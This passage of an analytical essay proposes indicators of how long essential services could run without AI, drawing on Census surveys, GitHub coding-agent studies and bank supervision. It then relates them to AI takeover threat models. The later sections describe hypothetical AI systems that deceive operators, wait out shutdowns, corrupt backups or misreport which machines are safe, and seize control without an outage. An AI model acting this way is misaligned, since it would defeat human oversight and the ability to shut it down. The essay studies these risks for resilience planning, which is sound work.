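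The survey question about jobs is a rough proxy for fallback capacity. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. Two years later, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change. These figures are mildly reassuring because they suggest that few businesses have been dismissing the people who could take over from AI.

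But the answers are counted by business, so a large cut at one big employer barely affects the result. The question also doesn't cover changes in the work employees do. The hypothetical software firm that moved 30 of its 50 writers to reviewing would have answered "no change", even though losing AI would now cut its output by 75%.

### Why use of AI is not the same as dependence

The most regular data on AI use come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% did. That November the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, since firms could now count AI they used for marketing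 or administration.

Under the broader wording, AI use has kept growing. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, shows it rising from 17.3% to 24.6% of all businesses over the eleven months to early October 2026, and from 18.1% to 27.6% in health care and social assistance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

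A regulator could use these numbers to decide where to look first. But they measure dependence poorly, because a firm that drafted one email with AI last week counts the same as an insurer that has handed all its claims over to AI. The housing agency would have answered "yes" in all three years.

Firms can use AI widely and still depend on it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of these firms could presumably have managed without AI at the time. Conversely, a hospital might use AI only to read emergency scans but be unable to run its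 emergency department without it.

Software is the one field where researchers can see some of the work itself. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 active GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, AI tools that carry out whole programming tasks. The traces were configuration files and signatures in commits and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 21, 2026. When they repeated the search on nearly the same projects in early April, the range was 26% to 33%.

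That is a good model for the indicator, because the researchers applied the same method to almost the same sample and published a range. But even these data depend heavily on which traces of the agents researchers look for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) examined more than 180 million repositories with several methods and found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 (about 3%). A census based on pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed Claude Code use. If developers changed how their tools sign commits, adoption could appear to rise or collapse when nothing else had changed.

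New software projects use coding agents so much more than old ones that an average across both hides the difference. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,794 projects that began after late August 2025. Between 72% and 76% had adopted an agent. Among new projects with visible agent files, 41% used AI in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older ones. These new projects are not typical of all software, since many are AI tools.

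Some of the GitHub data come closer to measuring dependence. The new projects were only a few months old and generally had fewer contributors than the older ones, but most had at least as many lines of code. Without AI, each contributor would have more code to look after. Projects that used agents from the start may also have nobody who has ever maintained the code by hand. Both points suggest where a test without AI would be most worthwhile, though neither gives a value for fallback capacity.

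About a third of the adopting projects in the February data used more than one tool. These projects may still depend on a single provider, because two tools can run on the same company's model, and a project may have set up a second tool once and never used it again.

### Keeping the minimum and the scenario fixed

In the three-year example, the agency could hide its decline by lowering the minimum. If it required 800 decisions a day in the first year, 650 in the second and 500 in the third, the shortfall would be 300 every year. Time to survive would stay at ten days, time to recover at 30 and the required buffer at 4,500 cases. Even if the agency had a good reason for each change, such as now renewing some support automatically, someone comparing the three annual reports would wrongly conclude that its margin for handling the original caseload had not changed.

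The minimum should therefore follow a fixed rule, such as deciding every urgent application within six days. The number of cases can then rise when more people need housing, but the agency can't lower it for its own convenience.

The scenario should also stay the same. It could be the sudden loss of all advanced AI on a busy Monday, with no date for its return. "Advanced" is hard to define consistently, because a model that counts as advanced in 2026 may be part of ordinary office software by 2029. If the regulator moved that model into the fallback without saying so, capacity would appear to recover. Publishing a list of what the scenario removes would prevent this. In any year the list changes, the regulator could calculate results from both the old and new versions.

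The Census survey had no such overlap, and its answers from before and after the November 2025 change are not directly comparable, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). On October 19, 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". This second change may affect the answers less because the meaning is the same, but a single series can't confirm that. The Bureau could have checked by giving half of the businesses the old wording for one round.

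Ranges show the uncertainty that single numbers leave out, which helps readers judge whether a change is real. If the agency knows its capacity to within 50 cases a day, its time to survive is 8.6 to 12 days in the first year and 6 to 7.5 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the decline is probably real. If it knows its capacity only to within 100 cases a day, the ranges are 7.5 to 15 days and 5.5 to 8.6 days, which do overlap. The agency would then have to wait for the third year's range of 4.3 to 6 days, which is entirely below the first year's, to be confident of a decline.

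### Reporting the weakest sectors

Cases, payments and scans are different units, so a national report needs a measure that works for all of them. The share of the required buffer that each sector has would do. At 100% or more, the sector gets through the whole recovery. Here are invented results for four sectors:

| Sector | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food distribution | 200% | 260% |
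| Payments | 180% | 200% |
| Phone networks | 150% | 150% |
| Hospital scans | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 142.5% | 157.5% |

The average has improved even though the hospitals' share has halved, and extra food in warehouses doesn't help hospitals read scans. A report should therefore start with the sectors below 100%, weakest first. The calculation for each of these should include the failure of any other sectors it needs to recover.

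Leading with the weakest sector can mislead, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a country tracks 12 sectors that all have exactly 100% of the buffer they need, and each estimate has a standard error of 20 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 67% on average, and a different sector is likely to be lowest each year. Publishing the weakest three or four sectors with their ranges would make a headline about one sector's chance low estimate less likely. The list of essential sectors should also stay the same, because adding sectors tends to push the lowest estimate down even if nothing has got worse.

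### Telling a real fall from noise

Tests without AI are expensive and somewhat risky, so a sector might run only one a year. Suppose each test of the agency's capacity has a standard error of 50 cases a day. The difference between two tests then has a standard error of

√(50² + 50²) = 71 cases,

and only a fall of about 140 or more would meet the usual 95% standard of statistical significance. The agency's annual fall of 150 is just large enough.

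A slower decline would be much harder to detect. If capacity fell each year by 50 cases a day, a straight line fitted to three annual tests would have only about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant fall. After four tests, the chance would be about 60%. By then capacity would be down from 500 to 350, and the required buffer would have more than doubled. Waiting for a significant result before acting could therefore let the decline continue until it is no longer easy to reverse.

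Testing four times a year would halve the standard error of the yearly average, from 50 to 25, if the errors are independent. The same slow decline would then have about an 80% chance of showing up by the third year. Each test could involve different teams, so that no one has to work without AI more often than before.

A regulator could also respond to weak evidence with a small step, such as ordering an extra test whenever the estimate falls two years in a row. If the true value had not changed, three estimates would still come out in descending order one time in six. That would be far too many false alarms for banning a product, but it seems acceptable for ordering another test.

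Some errors matter less for a trend than for a single estimate. If staff always work 10% harder during a test, every figure is 10% too high, but the proportional decline is correct. This is a reason to keep using an imperfect method for a few years instead of improving it for every test. Records that are easier to collect can also fill the gaps between tests. If the number of people who have recently done the work without AI is falling too, a drop in measured capacity is less likely to be noise.

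### How the indicator could mislead

Firms will prepare for the test once the result matters. A bank that knows the date could bring back retired reviewers just for the week. The best remedy is probably to choose the week and the teams at random and give a day's notice. A bank could then do well only by keeping its people in practice throughout the year, which is what the regulator wants. Short notice is dangerous where a mistake could kill someone, so hospitals would need to keep the AI running in the background for a supervisor to check, as in the example of the payment reviewers.

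Firms are likely to report recovery times that are too short, for the same reasons that Ford's suppliers were optimistic. A regulator could instead have each firm move a random 5% of its live work to its backup provider once a year and time every step. This wouldn't show whether the backup had enough capacity for the other 95%, or for all its other customers on the same day, so the regulator would have to check that separately with the provider. The regulator could use real incidents to correct the remaining promises. If a provider promised to recover in five days and took ten, the regulator could double the next recovery time it promised until a test justified a lower figure.

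Publishing the weakest sectors could also give attackers a list of targets, and firms have commercial reasons to hide how dependent they are. But if the regulator keeps everything secret, outsiders can't check its work, and firms in weak sectors face little pressure to improve. A reasonable compromise would be to publish ranges for whole sectors after a delay of some months, keep the names of firms and suppliers confidential, and let independent auditors inspect the raw data. If a sector has only two or three firms, even a range could identify the weak one, so the public report might give only the number of essential sectors below 100%.

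The last problem is the hardest for an annual indicator. Suppose the agency's fallback stays at 500 cases a day for years, and then a manager closes the manual team to save money. Time to survive drops from ten days to 3,000 / 800 = 3.75 days. Even if the agency could still add ten cases a day, which is doubtful with nobody left to train new staff, recovery would take 80 days and require a buffer of 32,000 cases. Every report before the closure would have shown no change, and a better test would not have helped, because those estimates were correct.

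Adoption can happen in one step. In the February GitHub data, all 48 repositories of ioBroker, a home automation project, showed traces of coding agents, and Robbes and colleagues describe the change as almost overnight. That doesn't mean ioBroker gave up any fallback, but a company could give one up just as quickly by cancelling a contract or closing a department.

Regulators could address this by requiring essential firms to give notice, perhaps six months ahead, before they close a manual team, scrap older software or drop a backup provider. The indicator would then include the capacity firms expect to have next year as well as what they have now. Some evidence suggests that firms can forecast such changes. In early 2025, around 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI six months later, and actual use at midyear was in line with that forecast, according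 to the Federal Reserve (2026). Firms may be less candid about closing a fallback than about adopting a fashionable technology, so notice should be mandatory rather than an optional survey question.

### What banking regulators were asking in October 2026

Someone could start collecting these figures soonest in banking, because examiners already visit banks and ask about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report that American regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published the questions and documents that examiners may use.

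By October the scrutiny had increased. Drawing on six unnamed people familiar with the matter, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, fearing that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. The ECB had already told banks in July to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defenses by October 31. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, notes that this applied to the European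 units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

These concerns are mostly about damage that AI might cause, such as a cyberattack or an out-of-control agent. Regulators were also paying more attention to banks' reliance on outside technology providers, which is closer to the problem of losing AI. But none of the questions that Anand and colleagues report is about how long a bank could keep working without AI.

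The two subjects overlap. A bank that has to shut down a misbehaving agent has lost AI, so its recovery plan should state who will do the agent's work and for how long. A plan written for cyberattacks may also assume that the bank's AI tools will help rebuild its systems, which would be impossible if the bank had to switch those tools off.

Examiners could therefore add two questions without starting a new program. One is how much of each important service the bank could provide on the first, seventh and thirtieth day without AI, and when it last tested this. The other is how long its most recent test of switching providers took. In the United States, at least, an examiner who found that a bank could last only a day without AI might struggle to make the bank do anything about it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the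 Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks formally.

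## What a shrinking margin would say about the risk of AI takeover

Suppose a regulator tracks these figures for several years and finds that the margin is shrinking in most essential sectors. Whether this makes an AI takeover more likely depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Society comes to depend on AI for essential services.
2. A provider or government withdraws the AI, it fails, or people have to switch it off.
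3. Essential services fail before replacements are ready.
4. People give way to whoever can restore the services, possibly the AI systems themselves, or are too weak to resist.

Time to survive and time to recover can test only the third step. They don't show how fast society will adopt AI, how likely society is to lose it, or what people will do once the water stops running.

Suppose that, over some period, there is a 20% chance of a long loss of all advanced AI, a 50% chance that such a loss causes essential services to fail, and a 10% chance that such a failure leads to people permanently losing control. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1% chance of takeover by this route. Better backups that cut the chance of services failing from 50% to 10% would reduce the chance of takeover to 0.2%.

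The steps also affect each other. If ministers expect hospitals to fail within a week of shutting down AI, they may never order the shutdown. Services would keep running, but people would still have yielded to the AI. What people believe about the margin therefore matters too, and an industry that exaggerates its dependence on AI could discourage a shutdown that society would survive.

### The case that dependence makes takeover easier

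AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes one version of this case in *What failure looks like* (2019). He supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, which they gain at first by being useful and looking harmless. Once society reaches "the point where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together, these systems may gain more from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

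Negative slack is a weaker condition. The housing agency with a slack of minus 20 days harms its applicants, but it eventually gets back to deciding 800 cases a day. Society reaches Christiano's point only if the failures also destroy its ability to rebuild, for instance because engineers have no power or food. Negative slack would probably appear first, so it could be an early warning.

Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would respond badly and make the shock worse, pushing other systems into unfamiliar conditions where they fail too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

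An estimate for ordinary conditions could miss this danger. Suppose hospitals can do 80% of their normal work without AI and can postpone a total of four days' worth. They can last 20 days, so if recovery takes 15, they have five days of slack. An epidemic that raises demand by 20% doubles the daily shortfall from 20% of normal work to 40%. The hospitals then last only ten days, and their slack falls to minus five days.

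Christiano also doubts that people would act in time. Reducing dependence could be very expensive, and if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning. AI outages so far are consistent with this, since nearly all ended too soon to show how long anyone would last without AI.

The argument is probably weakest on motive. Systems that already have a lot of influence would have a lot to lose in a catastrophe, so they might prefer to prevent one. A takeover would also require many of them to turn against people at about the same time, and no measurement of slack can show whether they would.

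*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI system seeks it. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to pay for schools, while one that lives on oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens. If AI does most of the work and its profits supply most of the taxes, every state could become more like an oil state. Companies and countries that hold back on AI would lose out to those that don't.

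Time to survive can also be applied in reverse, to how long an institution could keep going without its people. Suppose a tax office can let four days of work wait. If its staff do everything, a strike uses up that buffer in four days. If AI can do 90% of the work alone, the buffer lasts 40 days, and if AI can do all of it, the office can keep going indefinitely. As the office relies more on AI, it can probably also survive for less time without it. Both changes weaken the staff's bargaining position.

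Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Fallback capacity could therefore fall before AI does any of the work. If doctors stopped training as radiologists today, British hospitals would run out of newly qualified consultants in about five years, even if the AI turned out worse than expected.

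*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If a recession or a government order interrupted that progress, society might discover how dependent on AI it had become while enough people could still do the work.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. There are good reasons for caution. For example, one tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in testing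 but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want organizations to build safeguards that limit the damage when AI goes wrong. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for instance by applying a fixed rule. A circuit breaker stops operations when they cross a safety threshold, as when stock exchanges halt trading because prices are falling too fast. A fixed rule that keeps deciding cases lengthens time to survive by adding fallback capacity, while a circuit breaker prevents further harm but leaves the work undone.

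They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one model could then affect every application built on it. With more providers, a customer who lost one could probably recover sooner. But they accept that wide access to AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. And they concede that a company that is dominant enough and has a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it".

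The comparison with electricity is only partly reassuring, because societies came to depend on electricity even though it spread slowly. The Japanese manufacturers in Kajitani and Tatano's survey expected to keep only 6% of their output without it. The slow spread did give societies time to install generators and learn how to restart a dead grid.

AI may not allow as much time. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. By early 2026, about three-quarters of the new GitHub projects that Robbes and colleagues studied had adopted coding agents, although probably few of those projects are safety-critical. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI will resemble past technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right.

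Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, ask what society can do about AI that is already in use. They sort the options into avoiding harmful uses, defending against the first harm, and remedying its effects. Their suggestions bear on different steps of the takeover argument:

- Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes jobs until AI systems have proved trustworthy, which would slow the growth of dependence.
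- Hospitals could install backup power and cities could practice restarting the grid. These measures were meant for cyberattacks, but similar ones could lengthen time to survive and shorten time to recover after a loss of AI.
- Government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. This works only if someone else can do the job, so it requires adequate slack in the first place.

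Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in smoking and in pedestrian road collisions in Britain as evidence that societies adapt. They add that adaptation usually needs deliberate effort, and that measures against smoking came decades after its harm became widely understood. A delay that long would be far too long if a company can close its manual team in an afternoon.

People would also adapt during the loss by rationing, improvising and finding substitutes. Suppose banks can check 60% of suspicious payments without AI and can tolerate a backlog of two days' work. The table adds one hypothetical response at a time.

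| Response | Share of normal work needed | Share staff and software can do | Time to survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 60% | 5 days |
| Ration: check only the larger payments | 80% | 60% | 10 days |
| Improvise: borrow staff from other departments | 80% | 70% | 20 days |
| Substitute: bring back older software | 80% | 80% | No limit |

Several modest adjustments can therefore turn a five-day margin into an unlimited one, and a calculation that leaves them out may be much too pessimistic. But rationing would let more fraud through among the smaller payments. If customers wouldn't accept that, the banks have only lowered the minimum to make the result look better. Improvising also takes time, so the operators of a water plant that fails within an hour have little chance to do it.

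### Results that would favor each side

The most useful test for this dispute would assume a sudden loss of all advanced AI that affects food, power, water, health care and payments at the same time. The estimate for each sector would have to account for failures in the other four. Where fallback capacity returns gradually, the test should use the required buffer instead of slack.

| Result over several years | What it would suggest |
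| --- | --- |
| Positive slack in all five services, confirmed by tests | Society could lose AI without having to give way, as the resilience side expects |
| Positive slack that shrinks each year | Society is safe for now, but the argument from dependence may apply later |
| Negative slack that improves once people know about it | Dependence is real, but institutions correct it |
| Negative slack that grows each year despite warnings | Dependence is making the third step of the takeover argument more likely |

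How institutions respond to a bad result may reveal more than the result itself. Suppose a regulator reports that hospitals have only 20% of the buffer they need to keep reading scans without AI. If that rises to 60% within two years, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions. If it falls to 10%, and managers say they can't afford the extra staff while their competitors use AI, that supports Kulveit and colleagues' account of competitive pressure.

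The size of the shortfall also matters. A day without card payments is a nuisance for most people, but ten days without water could make a city uninhabitable. Negative slack in payments alone would only weakly support a scenario in which society can't recover.

Time to survive and time to recover could also help check broader measures of resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining an outcome, such as resilience to a forecasted shock, and then the capacities that might influence it. If a country scored well on those capacities but its hospitals failed a five-day test without AI, the score would need revising.

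### Whether a threat to switch AI off is believable

Time to survive also limits how long a government or company could deliberately keep an AI system shut down. Suppose engineers find signs that a widely used AI system is deceiving its operators, and they need 30 days to investigate. Essential services can last ten days without the system, and restarting it takes two days. A government that won't let services fail must order the restart by day 8, when the investigation is about a quarter complete. Anyone who knows these figures, including the provider and perhaps the AI system itself, can wait for the restart.

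If people no longer trust the system enough to restart it, it has to stay off until people or other systems can replace it. A threat to shut it down permanently is believable only if services can last that long. A country whose fallback capacity already meets the minimum could keep the system off indefinitely.

Short shutdowns can still be useful. If engineers need only two days to revoke the system's passwords and preserve the evidence, eight days is enough. The government could also switch off fewer systems. The housing agency, for instance, could last three times as long without one provider as without any advanced AI. A threat to switch off one provider is therefore more believable than a threat to switch off all of them, as long as the other providers' systems are trustworthy. When Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026, customers could still use other models.

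The threat is harder to repeat, because an agency that has used eight days of a ten-day margin has only two left until it clears its backlog. Regularly testing services without AI would probably do more for a government's credibility than publishing any number, because others could see the services coping.

Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that people might be unable to take back the work they had handed to AI, both because they would have no other options and because the AI systems could stop them. A longer time to survive helps only with the lack of options.

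### When something obstructs the recovery

Accidents and outages are poor evidence about a system that resists removal, because broken servers don't interfere with repairs. Even the criminals who encrypted the Irish health service's network handed over a key within a week. An AI system that wanted to keep its position might corrupt backups, misreport which machines were safe, or persuade managers to delay. Christiano also expects many people to sympathize with the AI systems, and some of those people might help them.

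Suppose obstruction slows the housing agency's recovery, so that the number of cases its staff can decide per day rises by only five each day instead of ten. A starting shortfall of 300 cases per day then takes 60 days to close instead of 30, and the required buffer doubles from 4,500 cases to 9,000.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. If food distribution would fail after an accident, when everyone is trying to help, it would almost certainly fail if an opponent were also obstructing the recovery. If it would survive an accident with a week to spare, an opponent might be able to use up that week.

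Exercises could reduce this uncertainty. A regulator could ask one team to restore a service while another secretly obstructs the work. It could also require organizations to keep backups and instructions where no AI can reach them. But the obstructing team can only try tricks its members think of. The danger is greatest when some copies of the AI are still running, because an AI that is completely off can't obstruct anything.

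### A takeover without an outage

AI systems could also take control without interrupting any service, so society would use up none of its survival time. Christiano describes leaders who still hold office but find that the automated army ignores their orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". The economy could grow and crime could fall while people lost their influence over both.

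This objection is largely correct. A country could measure its margin perfectly every year and still miss such a takeover. The margin would matter if people noticed in time, because it would affect whether they could switch the systems off without serious harm. But Christiano thinks even experts might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

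Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring influence directly. Their examples include AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. A regulator could add the reversed time to survive from the tax office example, which would rise as institutions came to need people less.

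### Routes that need no dependence

An AI system that controlled enough weapons could use them even against a society that could manage without AI for years. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that one could remove almost every aggravating factor he discusses and still have some risk.

In the invented example above, better backups cut the risk from dependence from 1% to 0.2%. If other routes added another 2%, the total would fall only from about 3% to 2.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that probabilities like these have no sound basis, because AI risk has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because backups can't reduce the risk from routes that don't involve dependence.

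### Whether AI could speed up recovery

Using AI more could in principle increase the margin by shortening recoveries. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) suggests that AI agents could give even small businesses a security team that installs patches and watches for suspicious activity around the clock. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend using AI for cyber defense. Such agents could help an organization recover from an ordinary cyberattack, or from losing one AI provider while others still work.

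Faster work shortens a recovery only if the work is causing the delay. When the unprepared agency switched providers, it was waiting for computing capacity, so an AI that finished the integration and testing in an hour would not have shortened the recovery.

If society lost all advanced AI, none would be available to help with repairs unless someone had set aside a system that could restart independently. If people had switched AI off because they distrusted it, they would have good reason to hesitate before letting a similar system manage the repairs.
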